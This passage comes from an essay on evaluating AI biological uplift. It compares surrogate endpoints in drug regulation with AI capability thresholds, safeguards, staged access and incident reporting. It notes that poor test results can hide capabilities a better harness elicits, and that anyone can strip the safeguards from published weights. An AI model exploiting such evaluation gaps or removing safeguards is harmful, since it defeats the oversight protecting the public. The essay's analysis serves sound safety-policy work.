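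Dose would be easier to improve. In 2000 the FDA approved the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for people exposed to anthrax, partly because the drug reached blood levels in human volunteers that were associated with better survival in infected animals. An uplift study could similarly record how much and how well participants use AI, and compare this with the most that a motivated user manages. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, many participants never showed the AI a photograph of their work, so they probably received a low dose.

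### What AI developers do now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a biological threshold that concerns uplift, roughly whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. The tests mostly measure something further from harm, such as answers to questions or written protocols.

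In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, including filters against dangerous biological requests and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the threshold for these safeguards, but could no longer rule it out. By September 2026 the company was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as past that threshold.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a poor test result can't rule out a dangerous capability. A model that completes a task clearly has the ability, but when a model fails, someone else may be able to get better results from it. In one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5% of the time. With better supporting software, it succeeded on its first attempt 71% of the time.

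Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that developers will get enough warning. Safety frameworks often rely on a model showing some weaker ability well before it becomes dangerous. But the dangerous ability could appear at the same time as the weaker one, or between rounds of tests. This is a good argument against treating a low score as proof of safety, but a weaker one against tests that trigger safeguards early, because a developer can set the threshold low.

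### What each mistake costs

If a drug's effect on a surrogate is misleading, the regulator may approve a drug that is useless or harmful. With dangerous AI capabilities, the more serious mistake is usually to wrongly take low uplift to mean low harm, because the developer may then release a dangerous model. If it wrongly takes high uplift to mean high harm, people lose the benefits of a safe model.

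A trial that is too small to detect an effect usually keeps a drug off the market, but it helps to get an AI model released if the developer treats "no significant uplift" as evidence of safety. The developer then has a reason to keep its trials small.

How sure a decision-maker needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose approving a bad drug for a mild condition would do nine times as much harm as refusing a good one. The regulator should then approve the drug only if the chance that it is bad is below 10%. If the disease is fatal and has no treatment, refusing a good drug might do three times as much harm as approving a bad one. Approval would then make sense as long as that chance is below 75%. This is why the law limits accelerated approval to serious diseases.

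For an AI model, suppose that withholding a safe model costs society 1 unit of benefit, and that releasing a dangerous one without safeguards costs 1,000 units. Safeguards prevent 90% of the harm but cost 0.05 units, because they also block some legitimate requests. The expected costs are then:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Withhold |
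|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | **0.01** | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | **0.15** | 1.00 |
| 1 in 50 | 20.00 | 2.05 | **0.98** |

With these invented numbers, the developer should release the model without safeguards only if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 1 in 18,000, and should withhold it if the chance is above roughly 1%. Between those thresholds, the developer should release it with safeguards, even though the model is very probably safe. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 makes sense on this reasoning.

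An uplift trial can change the decision, but only so far. Suppose the developer starts with a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. It runs a trial that would detect dangerous uplift 73% of the time, which is the chance that the trial by Hong and colleagues had of detecting a tripling of the odds of success. The trial also gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If it finds no uplift, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

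(0.02 × 0.27) / (0.02 × 0.27 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

This is low enough to release the model with safeguards, but about 100 times too high to release it without them. To justify release without safeguards, the trial would have to detect dangerous uplift 99.7% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that every dangerous model would produce uplift on the task in the trial. If one in 20 dangerous models is dangerous in some other way, a negative result can't bring the chance much below 0.1%, however many people take part. Developers would need a better surrogate, or several different ones, to lower it further.

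Safeguards can also be too strict. If they blocked so much legitimate research that the loss was 0.5 units instead of 0.05, releasing the model without them would be better as long as the risk was below about 1 in 1,800. Making the safeguards more accurate would then do more good than another uplift trial.

Decisions about productivity usually need much less evidence. A firm that buys a coding tool because it increases commits can cancel the subscription if releases don't improve. It should have better evidence before dismissing half its programmers, because they would be hard to rehire.

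### A laboratory trial every six months

Laboratory trials take too long for a developer to run one before each release. Companies usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out during the trial by Hong and colleagues. In an account METR published in February 2026, Righetti, who helped run the trial, proposed as a compromise that developers keep using benchmarks for each new model while researchers run a large trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do.

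The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions, but it took four people more than a year. Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. Future studies will be harder to run, particularly those that test whether AI helps teams of experts design something new.

Validating a benchmark with two trials a year would also be slow, because researchers need many pairs of effects and testing one model per trial would give them only ten in five years. They could test several models in each trial, and Righetti says adding another is straightforward once the participants are there. But if everyone can use all the models, the trial measures their combined effect. Comparing the models would require a separate group for each, and even groups of about 76 people were too small for a precise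 result.

Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Filters for dangerous requests took months to develop, so a company that waited for a bad result might have to delay a release or go ahead without filters. Using filters early also lets the company find out which harmless questions they block. The case for this proposal is stronger than the case for six-monthly trials, because early safeguards are useful even if laboratory uplift turns out to be a poor surrogate.

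The main objection to relying on later trials is that some releases can't be reversed. If users reach a model through the company's servers, the company can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model the same day, although users will still remember what they have learned from it. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. Righetti accepts this limit and means the proposal only for releases that can be reversed at least to a meaningful degree, and only if the risk between trials is tolerable.

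### Confirmatory trials, staged access and incident reports

A confirmatory drug trial is supposed to measure the true endpoint, whereas Righetti's trials would only measure a better surrogate. They would be more like the cancer trials that used progression-free survival, another surrogate, to confirm results based on tumour shrinkage. Righetti's trials could show that a benchmark overstates or misses uplift in the laboratory, but not how that uplift affects the number of attacks.

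With staged access, a developer gives a model to a limited group first, as Anthropic did when it let selected companies use Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. The FDA can similarly restrict how doctors use a treatment approved under the Animal Rule. Staged access gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer change its mind. But vetted companies are unlikely to misuse the model, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals will do with it.

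Developers could learn more from this stage by randomly choosing which suitable applicants get access first. Before everyone has the model, they could compare applicants with and without access on an outcome that matters, such as how quickly they fix software flaws. This would be a confirmatory trial of the benefits, and the random choice would serve the same purpose as Schultzberg's random audits.

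Incident reports come closest to measuring harm. In medicine, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain, evidence of side effects often arrives before evidence of benefit. With AI the order may be reversed, because people notice the benefits every day while a catastrophe may not happen for years. Reports work best for events that are rare and easy to recognise. Several patients died of liver failure after a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and their deaths quickly drew attention. The extra deaths from the heart drugs in CAST were hard to spot among the many ordinary deaths, as AI-assisted fraud is now among ordinary fraud.

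A biological attack would be easy to recognise, but a report of one would come too late. Reports of failed attempts and suspicious requests would be more useful. The Animal Rule also requires companies to plan how they would study a treatment if an emergency occurred. AI developers could similarly agree with investigators beforehand which records to keep and how to judge whether a model had made a difference to an attack.

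None of these checks can undo the release of a model's weights. A developer that wants to publish them could offer the model only through its own servers, with safeguards, until the next laboratory trial has tested it. The developer could then keep the weights private if the trial found a large effect. Waiting would delay some benefits, and would do less good if a competitor had already published an equally capable model.
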